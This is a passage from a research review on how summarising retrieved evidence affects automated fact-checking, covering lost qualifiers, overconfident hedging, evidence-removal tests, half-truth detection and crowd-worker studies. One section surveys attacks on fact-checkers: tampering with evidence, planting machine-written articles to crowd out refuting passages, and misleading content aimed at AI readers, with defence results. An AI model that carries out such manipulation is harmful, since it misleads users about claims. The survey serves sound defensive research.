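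The models' ranking depends on the type of evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4-mini on parallel cases but well below it on the science questions. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 60.3% on science to 22.6% on policy, where a summary must also specify which country each rule applies to. A developer who tests summarisers on only one type of evidence could easily pick the wrong model.

For the conditional cases, the researchers also measured how often each system kept the condition itself. Gemma-4-31B kept it in 85.2% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 83.5%, but GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 50.1% and EXIT in 25.1%. This is the benchmark's most direct evidence on lost qualifiers, and it shows that a model can lose them about half the time even when prompted to keep them.

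A summary can contain the right facts and still mislead, as one parallel case shows. The question is which county contains Lirion, a community "in the state where the series Midnight Spotlight is set". The text describes two series with that title, a drama set in Virelia and a documentary set in Nocturnia, and each state has its own Lirion in a different county. Gemma-4-31B kept both states and both counties but dropped the words "drama" and "documentary", so its summary describes one series with two incompatible settings. A reader model could still list both counties, but it could not infer from the summary that there were two series. In fact-checking, the same mistake could make two compatible sources appear to contradict each other and lead to a verdict of "conflicting evidence" on a claim that is merely ambiguous. Of the 16 compressors compared on this case, only Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved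 all four propositions.

### Length, position and type of compressor

The default length limit allowed about two sentences for each reasoning step or point of view. Man and colleagues also tried half and double that limit. Doubling it raised Gemma-4-31B's score on conditional cases from 71.2% to 85.9% and lengthened its average summary from 94 tokens to 166, which was still only about a fifteenth of the length of the source.

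Very short summaries did much worse. At half the default limit, Gemma-4-31B's summaries of conditional cases averaged 55 tokens, and only 47.5% were complete. Hazarika and colleagues limited their fact-checking summaries to 35 words, or roughly 45 tokens, which is slightly shorter than that average.

Raising the length limit helped little when a compressor selected the wrong material. Going from half to double the default limit raised the scores of the three strongest models by an average of 32.8 percentage points, but those of the three weakest by only 3.9. BRIEF-Pro improved from 8.2% to 63.9% on conditional cases, which follow a single line of reasoning, but only from 0.0% to 0.9% on parallel cases.

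To test the effect of position, the researchers moved the relevant paragraphs around in the 400 shortest parallel cases and had three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters summarize them. When about half of the text separated the evidence for the two meanings, the share of complete summaries was 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points lower than when the evidence was side by side. Moving the evidence to opposite ends of the text lowered the share further for two models, but the third did slightly better than with the evidence side by side.

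The models were also usually more likely to keep the first fact about whichever meaning came first, by 2.5 to 10.6 points. The only exception was one model, which showed a small reversal when the evidence was at opposite ends. In a fact-checking system, a search engine's ranking often determines the order of the evidence, so a summary could be more likely to drop a source's facts simply because the source ranked lower. The researchers did not test whether larger models have the same weakness.

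Extractive and abstractive compressors lose evidence in different ways. In 2,540 parallel and imbalanced cases where both EXIT and BRIEF-Pro lost something, the extractive EXIT kept incomplete evidence for more than one meaning or view 70% of the time, while the abstractive BRIEF-Pro kept evidence for only one 62% of the time. For fact-checking, the fragments may be less dangerous, because a stray sentence about a second trial gives the reader model a cue to search again, while a fluent summary of the first trial gives no sign that the second exists.

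When larger models fail, they tend to omit fewer propositions. On 991 cases that all four Gemma-4 models failed, the smallest model missed exactly one proposition 15.8% of the time, and the largest did so 61.0% of the time. The share of failures with four or more missing propositions fell from 24.6% for the smallest model to 5.7% for the largest. The larger models' summaries are therefore more useful, but their omissions are harder to notice because a summary with a single missing condition looks complete.

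### How far the benchmark results can be trusted

GPT-5.2 judged whether each proposition had survived. Man and colleagues compared 300 of its judgements with manual ones and found 93% agreement, ranging from 91% on conditional cases to 95% on parallel ones. Errors affect All-Rec more than an average, because All-Rec depends on several correct judgements per case. If each judgement were independently right 93% of the time, all four judgements in a case would be right only about 75% of the time. However, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out across thousands of cases, and the error rate on the whole benchmark may differ because the checked sample was deliberately balanced. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the judge's errors could hardly explain the gap between 67% and 6%.

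The test included only two proprietary models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both are small. The results don't show how well the largest commercial models preserve evidence, though the Gemma models improved with size, which suggests that the largest commercial models would do better.

The texts are also artificial. More than half of the cases (2,264 of 4,102) use fictional names and rewritten passages. The others use real web pages, but the researchers inserted the minority views as single sentences in paragraphs about something else. Outside the benchmark, a dissenting study often has its own article, which a summariser might be more likely to keep. The benchmark is best suited to comparing compressors and showing what they tend to lose. It doesn't measure how often a working fact-checking system loses the same things.

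### Broader conclusions in science summaries

Studies of science summaries provide evidence from real documents. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

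- A statement about particular people or quantities becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

In one example, an abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood-sugar control in this group. The summary kept the population but omitted the dose, the placebo comparison, the duration and the body mass index result. Omitting the duration could change the verdict on a claim about long-term use.

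The next table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broadened conclusion when the abstract did not. The first results are for a plain request for a summary, and the second are for the same request with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Asked for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
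| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Changes from a broad conclusion to a narrow one were rare, at 0% to 5% in these conditions. Because the errors mostly went the other way, they would not cancel out over many documents and would consistently make the evidence look stronger or more general than it was.

Asking for accuracy usually made broad conclusions more likely. Across the models, it multiplied the odds of one by 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.3). The odds are the chance that a summary has a broad conclusion divided by the chance that it doesn't. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it, but they did not test this. The effect also varied greatly between models, from a large increase for DeepSeek to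 a decrease for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the researchers tried only one wording. This is a good reason not to rely on a general request for accuracy, but it doesn't show that every such request makes summaries worse.

The researchers also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek's summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. However, the experts were writing for other doctors, while the models' prompts named no audience. Press officers or journalists might have done worse than the experts.

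A broad conclusion can still be correct. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, calls the study by Peters and Chin-Yee careful but recommends taking its conclusions "with a grain of salt", and notes that it defines overgeneralisation in a very specific way. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary's wording was broader than the source's, not whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so a change of tense was enough to count. For the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" loses less than dropping the dose and duration of a drug trial, but the study's count treats them the same.

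Newer models have since replaced the ten in that experiment. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested two of them but did not repeat the summarising experiment. The researchers asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate differently worded research conclusions on five-point scales. Both models rated unqualified conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, and scientists in psychology and biomedicine rated them lower than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a typical finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified wording in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek, like most people, preferred "this study suggests". These preferences may help explain why some models drop qualifiers, but they don't show what a model does when it summarises.

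### Lost hedges

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how hedges get lost when language models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. They used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. People often disagree about which version sounds more certain, and agreement among 129 annotators was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did.

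When five models paraphrased single scientific findings, they changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. When they rewrote the findings as news, they changed it in 44% to 75%. Most of the changes were slight, and the range for news falls to 4% to 16% when only clear differences are counted. Even a larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

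A test on 500 whole abstracts is closer to evidence condensation because its tasks included summarising. Belem and colleagues matched each claim in an abstract with its counterpart in the new text. Certainty changed for 15% to 25% of the matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They call this initial evidence because they had not checked the matching method against human judgements to the same standard. The percentages also exclude claims that disappeared.

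Shortening only partly explains why outputs sound too certain. Shorter outputs were more likely to have this problem, which makes sense because words such as "may" and "possibly" are easy to cut. But several models also made 45% to 55% of findings more certain in news versions that differed from the original by at most one word. An extractive compressor avoids this kind of rewording.

Repeated rewriting can make claims sound even more certain, which is a concern for systems that summarise each article and then merge or rewrite the summaries. In radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became a statement that the effusions "may be present", and finally that they "are present". With scientific findings, though, nearly all of the change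 came in the first rewrite.

When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of changed findings fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The instruction about certainty also made decreases in certainty about as common as increases. This removes the overall bias, but an individual claim may still be checked against changed evidence.

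The two studies disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, and they recommend it. Belem and colleagues found that the lowest setting increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a developer would have to test the setting on their own system.

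### Lost disagreement

The benchmark's imbalanced cases mostly contain answers that can all be valid at once, such as the return policies of different countries. Real evidence sets also contain sources that contradict each other. Fewer measurements exist for those cases, and they come from other fields.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares summaries of conflicting historical accounts. Ordinary summaries tended to present a false consensus, while those from a prompt that told the model to preserve the conflict did better on neutrality, attributing statements to sources and keeping the disagreement. In the paper's example, one source reports 15,000 casualties and another reports 1,500. A summary that averaged them would give 8,250, which neither source supports. A fact-checker needs both numbers and the source of each.

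Summaries can also favour majority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 300 public comments on each of several topics, using software to identify unusual opinions. Every model represented these opinions less well than other opinions. The gap was 0.0364, compared with 0.0011 for randomly chosen comments. This 34-fold difference is large mainly because the gap for random comments was almost zero, so the consistency across models and topics is more informative than the ratio.

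*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) attributes this tendency to summarisers that treat frequency as a sign of importance. This may be reasonable for public comments, where the number of people who hold a view matters. In fact-checking, it can cause serious errors, because twenty news articles may repeat one press release while a single article reports the only independent test.

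Uncertainty about what a speaker means can disappear in the same way. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) reports an experiment on conversations with unresolved ambiguities, in which 62.5% of summaries presented the matter as settled. The experiment used dialogue rather than documents, but a fact-checker faces a similar risk when "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state.

Some disagreements between sources deserve less space in a summary than others. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) presents a data set that separates conflicts with a correct answer, such as when one source is out of date or spreads misinformation, from conflicts that call for a summary of the different views, such as when sources take different perspectives. This distinction is harder to apply in fact-checking, because the purpose of a check is often to decide whether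 a source is wrong. A summariser that drops a source as wrong makes that decision before the reader model sees the evidence.

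## How missing context changes the verdict

Leaving something out of a summary doesn't always change the verdict. When it does, the least harmful change is to "not enough information". That would be the only possible change if every statement in the evidence set were true and carried its own qualifiers. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a few statements still follows when more are added. A summary made of such statements could lose a proof, but the full evidence set would still prove any claim that the summary proved.

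### How an omission produces a wrong label

In real evidence sets, many statements depend on a qualifier given elsewhere, and sources can contradict one another. In the example of the invented stroke drug, a summary that omits the limit on age and blood pressure makes a claim that needed a qualifier appear "supported". A summary that omits the trial that found no benefit makes a disputed claim look settled. In both cases the condensed evidence supports the wrong verdict, so even a perfect reader model would get it wrong.

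Other errors come from the reader model. Suppose the summary contains no trial results, only the sentence "Doctors often prescribe the drug to prevent strokes". The right verdict is "not enough information", but the model may count the sentence as support because it shares words with the claim. If the drug is real, the model may also use information from its training in place of the missing results.

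Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much accuracy drops when evidence is harder to find by checking the same 293 claims twice with one nine-billion-parameter model. In the first round, the system searched small collections of evidence that annotators had selected, and a single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. In the second, it searched about twenty million Wikipedia passages or a full archive of web pages for each claim, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. The larger collections also contain more distracting text, so missing evidence can't explain the whole drop.

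### Removing evidence as a test

A more direct test is to remove part of the evidence and check whether the model detects the gap. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to use this test to examine what evidence fact-checking models treat as sufficient. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three small language models far weaker than today's, after training them on three data sets of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In FEVER, one sentence usually settles the claim. VitaminC pairs claims with earlier and later versions of an edited sentence, and HoVer has claims that depend on two to four sentences from different articles.

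The researchers started with claims that all three models had labelled correctly from the complete evidence. Their program then removed either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a prepositional phrase, a subordinate clause, an adjective, an adverb, a number or part of a date. Removing an optional part left the sentence grammatical and was unlikely to turn support into contradiction. Three crowd workers judged whether each shortened text was still enough to reach the original verdict, and they agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.81).

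| After the removal | Cases | Cases people judged insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three models treated the evidence as sufficient | 1,000 | 430 |
| The models disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All three models treated the evidence as insufficient | 1,000 | 972 |

The models were nearly always right when they agreed that something was missing, but they were wrong 43% of the time when they agreed that the evidence was still sufficient. The researchers chose equal numbers for the three groups, so the table doesn't show how often models fail to notice missing information in ordinary use.

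Removing whole sentences caused the most trouble, especially in HoVer. In 200 HoVer cases, a sentence was missing and all three models classified the remaining evidence as sufficient. People judged it insufficient in 156 of them. Of the removals tested, this is the most similar to an extractive condenser keeping one half of a two-part argument and discarding the other.

Among the smaller removals, the models were worst at detecting missing adverbs, with 21% accuracy, and best at detecting missing dates, with 63%. This is probably because a missing adverb leaves a less visible gap. One claim in the data is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. Without the word "heavily", the evidence still shows that he revised it, and nearly every word of the claim still has a match. But if a claim gives a year and the evidence no longer contains one, a model can detect the mismatch from the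 words alone. The low accuracy on adverbs matters for condensation because summarisers easily drop hedges, many of which are adverbs, such as "possibly", "usually" and "approximately".

Atanasova and colleagues improved the detection of missing information by adding shortened evidence, labelled "not enough information", to the training data. They chose examples that the other two models had classified as insufficient. BERT's macro F1 for recognising insufficient evidence on HoVer rose from 58 to 75. Ordinary verdicts also improved, by up to 2.6 points. In the test, ALBERT detected missing information most often, but it was also the most likely to classify sufficient evidence as insufficient.

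### What newer models do

Newer language models also give verdicts without the evidence for them. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences it was based on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this up to four times. Every claim was originally labelled "supported" or "refuted", so a model that relied on the evidence should have switched to "not enough information", and its accuracy against the original labels should have fallen to zero. The table shows how much of its original accuracy on FEVER each model kept.

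| Model | After one removal | After four removals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fact-checking training | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to abstain | 1% | 0% |

Keeping a verdict after one removal isn't always a mistake, because another sentence in the same article may also justify it. This explanation is weaker after four removals. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining verdicts mainly to what the models remember from training.

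Ordinary fact-checking training made Llama much more likely to keep its verdict when the evidence was removed. Every claim in the training data came with its evidence, so the model never saw a case in which it should abstain. It was right 96% of the time with complete evidence, so a test using only complete evidence would have missed the problem. The version trained to abstain also saw each claim without its evidence, with "not enough information" as the correct answer. It was about as accurate on FEVER with complete evidence, but it scored 75% on a set of climate claims, compared with 84% after ordinary training.

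If a model learned the answer to a claim in training, it may give the right verdict even when the summary leaves out important context. A developer who looks only at accuracy would then conclude that the condensation worked, although the model can't rely on its training to check a claim about last week's news.

A summary that has lost the decisive sentence usually still contains text on the same subject, which makes it harder for a model to recognise as insufficient than an empty one. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested this on scientific claims in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* by training DeBERTa with different kinds of examples labelled "not enough information". The test set had 54 cases in which human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but didn't settle it.

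DeBERTa recognised none of the 54 when its training examples had a placeholder instead of evidence. When the examples contained unrelated passages, it recognised 22% and labelled 57% "supported". It recognised 69% after training on passages that shared many words with a claim without settling it, and about 92% after training on a mixture of all five kinds of example. A verdict model may therefore score very well on "not enough information" in a benchmark and still accept a claim because of a related but incomplete summary.

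Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with no special training for the task, recognised 96% of the 54 cases, partly because it overused the label "not enough information". It gave that label to 45% of a wider test set, when it was correct for only about 35%. After training on placeholders alone, the model recognised only 1% of the hard cases. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues tested the largest current models, which may do better.

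*InteGround* (2025) compares language models with NLI models, which are smaller models trained to detect entailment. The language models tended to treat incomplete evidence as entailing the claim, and on one data set they did much worse than random guessing. The NLI models were less likely to do this. Adding an NLI model's output to the prompt made the language model better at detecting gaps in the evidence but less accurate when the evidence was complete.

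A fact-checking system can wrongly abstain even when it has the complete evidence, so an abstention doesn't show that condensation removed something. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their system had labelled "not enough information" although the correct verdict was "supported" or "refuted". In 33 of them, the complete evidence had reached the reader model. The model abstained in 15 of these cases, and the system's rules overturned its verdict in the other 18.

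### When only one passage refutes the claim

Some evidence sets contain very little that could refute a false claim, so losing a single passage can change the verdict. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) studied how PolitiFact and Snopes, two American fact-checking sites, had refuted 100 false or misleading claims. They excluded 25 claims that didn't suit text-based checking, such as those about manipulated images, and sorted the other 75 by the main way the fact-checkers had refuted them.

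| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Found what the claim was based on and showed that the reasoning was wrong | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| Traced the claim to a source that was not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

Automated systems normally look for evidence that contradicts the claim itself, but fact-checkers relied mainly on that strategy for only 20 of the 75 claims. The paper's main example of the difficulty is a false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Until someone checks such a claim, nobody has a reason to write that vaccine production will *not* kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding its false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, which is harvested from sharks.

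This is a problem for claim-focused summaries, because the text that exposes a false assumption may look irrelevant to the claim. Another claim in the study, that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022, was a misreading of tax legislation. The text of the law helps refute the claim only if the checker knows that the claim came from it, so a summary that quoted the law accurately but left out that connection could be useless.

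Because refuting passages are scarce, losing one is also more likely to change the verdict. Suppose that condensation keeps each passage 80% of the time, independently of the others. If three passages each refute the claim, the chance of losing all of them is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If only one does, the chance is 20%. The condenser is therefore much less reliable on claims with little evidence against them, even though it keeps the same share of passages on average.

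Supporting passages can outnumber refuting ones even when a claim is false. Glockner and colleagues examined the search results for 100 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a collection of claims from fact-checking sites. They found supporting evidence for 40 of the claims, and for 35 of those the evidence was itself misinformation. Only 15 claims had refuting evidence that didn't come from an existing fact-check. A summariser that treats repetition as a sign of importance would tend to keep the supporting passages and drop the refuting ones.

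Tests on such collections can also make condensation look safer than it is. The researchers found signs of "leaked" evidence, meaning text from a fact-check or from a page repeating its conclusion, for about 70% of the 16,244 MultiFC misinformation claims they checked. A BERT classifier scored a micro F1 (here the same as accuracy) of 59 on PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence and 26 on those without it. A summary that keeps one leaked sentence, such as "the story is a hoax", can lead to the right verdict even if it has lost everything else, but a new claim has no such sentence to keep.

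The researchers analysed only false or misleading claims from two English-language sites, so the proportions they found may not hold elsewhere. True claims raise the opposite problem of a single supporting passage.

### Looking for what a true claim leaves out

A speaker can also mislead by omission. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) define a half-truth as a claim that is accurate but omits evidence that would substantially change the impression it gives. Their program, TRACER, re-examines another fact-checking system's verdicts, particularly verdicts of "true".

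One example is the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS, a system that splits a claim into smaller ones and checks each in turn, labelled it true because bills had risen during Barack Obama's presidency. TRACER re-examines such a verdict as follows.

1. A trained classifier compares each evidence sentence with the claim. It marks a sentence "presented" if the claim states or implies its content, and "hidden" if the sentence is relevant but the claim doesn't mention it.
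2. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained for this step writes out the conclusion that the claim invites. Here, it was that Obama's economic policies were to blame for the higher bills.
3. A language model uses the evidence to write yes/no questions about that conclusion, and turns them into assumptions the conclusion depends on. One assumption in this case might be that bills had risen more slowly under earlier presidents.
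4. The model supposes that each assumption is false and judges whether the conclusion would still hold. If it wouldn't, TRACER treats the assumption as important.
5. The program searches the hidden sentences for any that support or contradict an important assumption, using text similarity and an NLI model. It found that electricity rates had risen significantly faster under George W. Bush.
6. A language model reconsiders the verdict with this evidence and the intended conclusion in view. It changed the label to "half-true". If the search finds nothing critical, the original verdict stands.

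Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on PolitiFact-Hidden, a data set of 14,994 claims with evidence from PolitiFact's articles. They removed the part of each article that explains the ruling and combined PolitiFact's six ratings into three. The "half-true" category covers "Mostly True" and "Half True". "Mostly False" counts as false, even though PolitiFact uses that rating for claims that ignore critical facts. GPT-4o-mini did most of the labelling of presented and hidden sentences, and it agreed with human judgements on 88% of a sample of 50.

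The next table gives results on 2,000 test claims from 2020 to 2025. The researchers added TRACER to HiSS and to a simpler system that prompts a language model to reason step by step. Recall here is the share of half-true claims the system found.

| System | Accuracy, all claims | Half-true precision | Half-true recall | Half-true F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 78.3% | 53.7% | 37.9% | 44.4 |
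| HiSS with TRACER | 81.9% | 55.3% | 66.8% | 60.5 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 76.3% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 52.8 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 78.5% | 48.5% | 79.3% | 60.2 |

The accuracy figures look less impressive given that 1,501 of the 2,000 claims were false, so always answering "false" would score 75%. The gain on half-truths is more convincing. With TRACER, HiSS found about 271 of the 406 half-true claims, up from about 154. But it also wrongly labelled about 219 other claims half-true, up from about 133, so nearly half of the claims it flagged as misleading by omission were flagged wrongly.

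Step 4 reduces false alarms. When the researchers left it out and treated every assumption as important, F1 for half-truths rose slightly to 61.2, but macro F1 over all three labels fell from 65.7 to 61.7 because of extra false positives. Almost any claim leaves out something relevant, and the difficult part is deciding whether the missing fact matters. TRACER assumes that a claim has one clear intended conclusion, which isn't always true, and its tests covered only American politics.

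TRACER can detect only omissions by the speaker, because it chooses the hidden evidence from sentences the system already has. If condensation has removed the sentence about rates under Bush, step 5 cannot recover it and the verdict stays "true". A claim-focused summary is more likely to drop such sentences, since they may share few words with the claim. A system should therefore run this kind of check on the full evidence, before condensing it. The PolitiFact articles in the test made the task easier than it would be in practice, because a journalist had already found and written down the missing context.

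*Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) reports that misinformation omits comparisons and the views of affected people more often than real news does, while real news more often leaves out complexity. A model identified these omissions, so the pattern depends partly on what it could detect. The finding suggests that hidden sentences deserve particular care when they contain the views of affected people or comparisons, such as the sentence about Bush.

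### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wants a false claim to pass can deliberately cause similar losses. Liu and colleagues survey 53 methods of attacking automated fact-checkers, 13 of which tamper with the evidence. The experiments they describe target the search or the verdict model, so the implications for condensers are mostly inferred.

Some attackers edit relevant documents to hide the part that bears on the claim. In one experiment in the survey, attackers paraphrased evidence and left out the important passages. A search model still returned 54.4% of the edited evidence, and verdicts of "supported" or "refuted" changed to "not enough information". A condenser can't restore what the edit removed, and comparing its summary with the edited document wouldn't reveal the omission. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers later tampering, after a system has retrieved its passages but before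 it builds the model's prompt. Condensation happens between those two steps, so a system needs to protect its stored text as well as choose trustworthy websites.

Other attacks plant machine-written articles among the evidence. In experiments, accuracy fell further as more articles were added, and claims with too little evidence for a verdict were especially vulnerable. The survey concludes that fact-checking models are more easily misled without competing evidence, and that a small amount of refuting evidence gives them some protection. If the same holds for condensed evidence, a summary that drops the only refuting passage also removes a defence against planted text.

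Limiting the amount of evidence creates a further weakness, because planted text can use up the space. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this risk for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Each planted document may look relevant and harmless by itself but do damage by displacing other evidence. For example, eight similar passages could fill all the evidence slots in the fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues examined. Proposed defences include limiting how much evidence comes from one source, requiring variety among the selected passages, and cutting text only at natural breaks. These measures would also help against accidental repetition.

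Attackers can also write misleading content for an automated reader. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden instructions to the model. A false or one-sided document can mislead the model without instructions, so software that looks for hidden instructions won't detect it.

His experiment comes closest to testing a condenser. He gave 19 language models 60 fictional scenarios in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked whether to include the document in a summary for the user. Without protection, the models included it 89% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 62% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98% for several others. They included documents about fake charities almost every time, and financial and medical documents about three-quarters of the time.

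Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both.

| Protection | Lowest inclusion rate | Highest inclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 98.3% |
| Sentence refuting the document | 3.3% | 76.7% |
| Warning about the source | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Both | 0.0% | 31.7% |

With both protections, eight of the 19 models rejected every misleading document. Larger models weren't consistently safer, and in several families the smallest model did best. The test did not measure how often the models would reject honest documents, so a model that excluded everything would have scored perfectly. It also tested decisions about whole documents, while a condenser has to decide about individual sentences, often from many sources.

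The results support keeping information about sources in summaries. A warning about the source usually worked better than a refutation, but a summary that reports a document's content without its origin gives the reader model no sign that the source may be unreliable.

Liu and colleagues found published defences for only 13 of the 53 attacks. Thirteen of the attacks tamper with evidence, and only two of these have a published defence. One defence combines keyword search with search by meaning, so that relevant articles rank above filler. The other is the training method by Atanasova and colleagues, which helps a model detect that evidence is missing but can't recover it.

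The protections in Schlichtkrull's experiment also depended on refutations and warnings that he supplied. In practice, a system would have to produce them itself, and he notes that the best automated fact-checkers are right about only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. It would also have to search for more evidence and condense that too.

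## How people judge claims from summarised evidence

People sometimes make the final judgement about a claim from condensed evidence. Some projects pay crowd workers to rate claims, and workers should get through more claims if they read summaries instead of whole web pages. A person who distrusts a summary can open the source if the system provides it. Experiments have tested how well people judge claims from summaries, how often they open the evidence, and how a wrong summary affects their memory of something they saw themselves.

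### Whole pages against summaries

In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) compared summaries with full web pages. They took 120 statements that PolitiFact had rated, 20 for each of its six ratings, and used Bing to find at least ten pages about each one. One group of 100 American workers could read the full pages, while another 100 could read only a summary of each page, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model.

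The summaries were claim-focused. The prompt gave the model the statement and one page, and asked it to describe the page and list at least five points, concentrating on those related to the statement. It also asked for responses that were "positive in nature", which is an odd instruction when the evidence may be unfavourable. Roitero and colleagues did not test the effect of this instruction. They also did not check their summaries for faithfulness or coverage, as Chen and colleagues had done with theirs.

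Each worker rated six of the statements, one for each PolitiFact rating, and two control statements with obvious answers. The screen showed a statement and a list of titles and snippets, like a page of search results. Clicking a title opened either the page or its summary. Five workers rated each statement, so each group produced 600 judgements. Roitero and colleagues scored these individually and also combined the five ratings for each statement.

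| Measure | Whole pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of individual workers | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average distance from PolitiFact's rating, in steps | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Accuracy of the most common rating among five workers | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy of the median rating | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy of the average rating | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Hours for 600 judgements | 23.67 | 20.50 |

None of the differences in accuracy or error was statistically significant. The difference in time was, but summaries saved only about 19 seconds per judgement (123 seconds, compared with 142 for pages). This lets workers make about 15% more judgements in the same time, not "nearly double" as the paper's conclusion says. The paper's cost totals are also unreliable, because they multiply the hours by a wage in dollars and give the result in pounds.

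### Whether the summaries kept what mattered

Roitero and colleagues conclude that summarising preserves the critical information that workers need for accurate judgements. The experiment gives this only limited support.

The difference between whole pages and summaries wasn't statistically significant, but it could still be real. The most common rating was correct for about 50 of the 120 statements with whole pages and about 46 with summaries. A rough calculation, treating the two sets of results as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval from 16 percentage points worse with summaries to 8 points better. An experiment of this kind would need about 2,400 statements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 42% to 38%. Summaries also did slightly worse on all nine combined measures in the paper (accuracy and two measures of error, for each of three ways of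 combining the ratings). Because all nine use the same judgements, this is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be.

The individual errors support the conclusion better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average distance from the truth runs from 0.17 of a step worse with summaries to 0.11 of a step better, which makes a large average effect unlikely. But the average could hide serious harm to a few claims. If summaries moved the ratings of 5% of statements two steps further from the truth and didn't affect the rest, the average distance would rise by only 0.1 of a step, which is within that interval.

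Accuracy was also low in both groups. The workers chose the correct rating 31% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six ratings. Their average squared error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, was 3.06 with pages and 3.27 with summaries. Answering "Mostly False" to every statement would have scored 3.17. If the workers gained little from the evidence, shortening it could not have lowered their accuracy much. The experiment had no third group judging without evidence, which would have shown how much either version helped.

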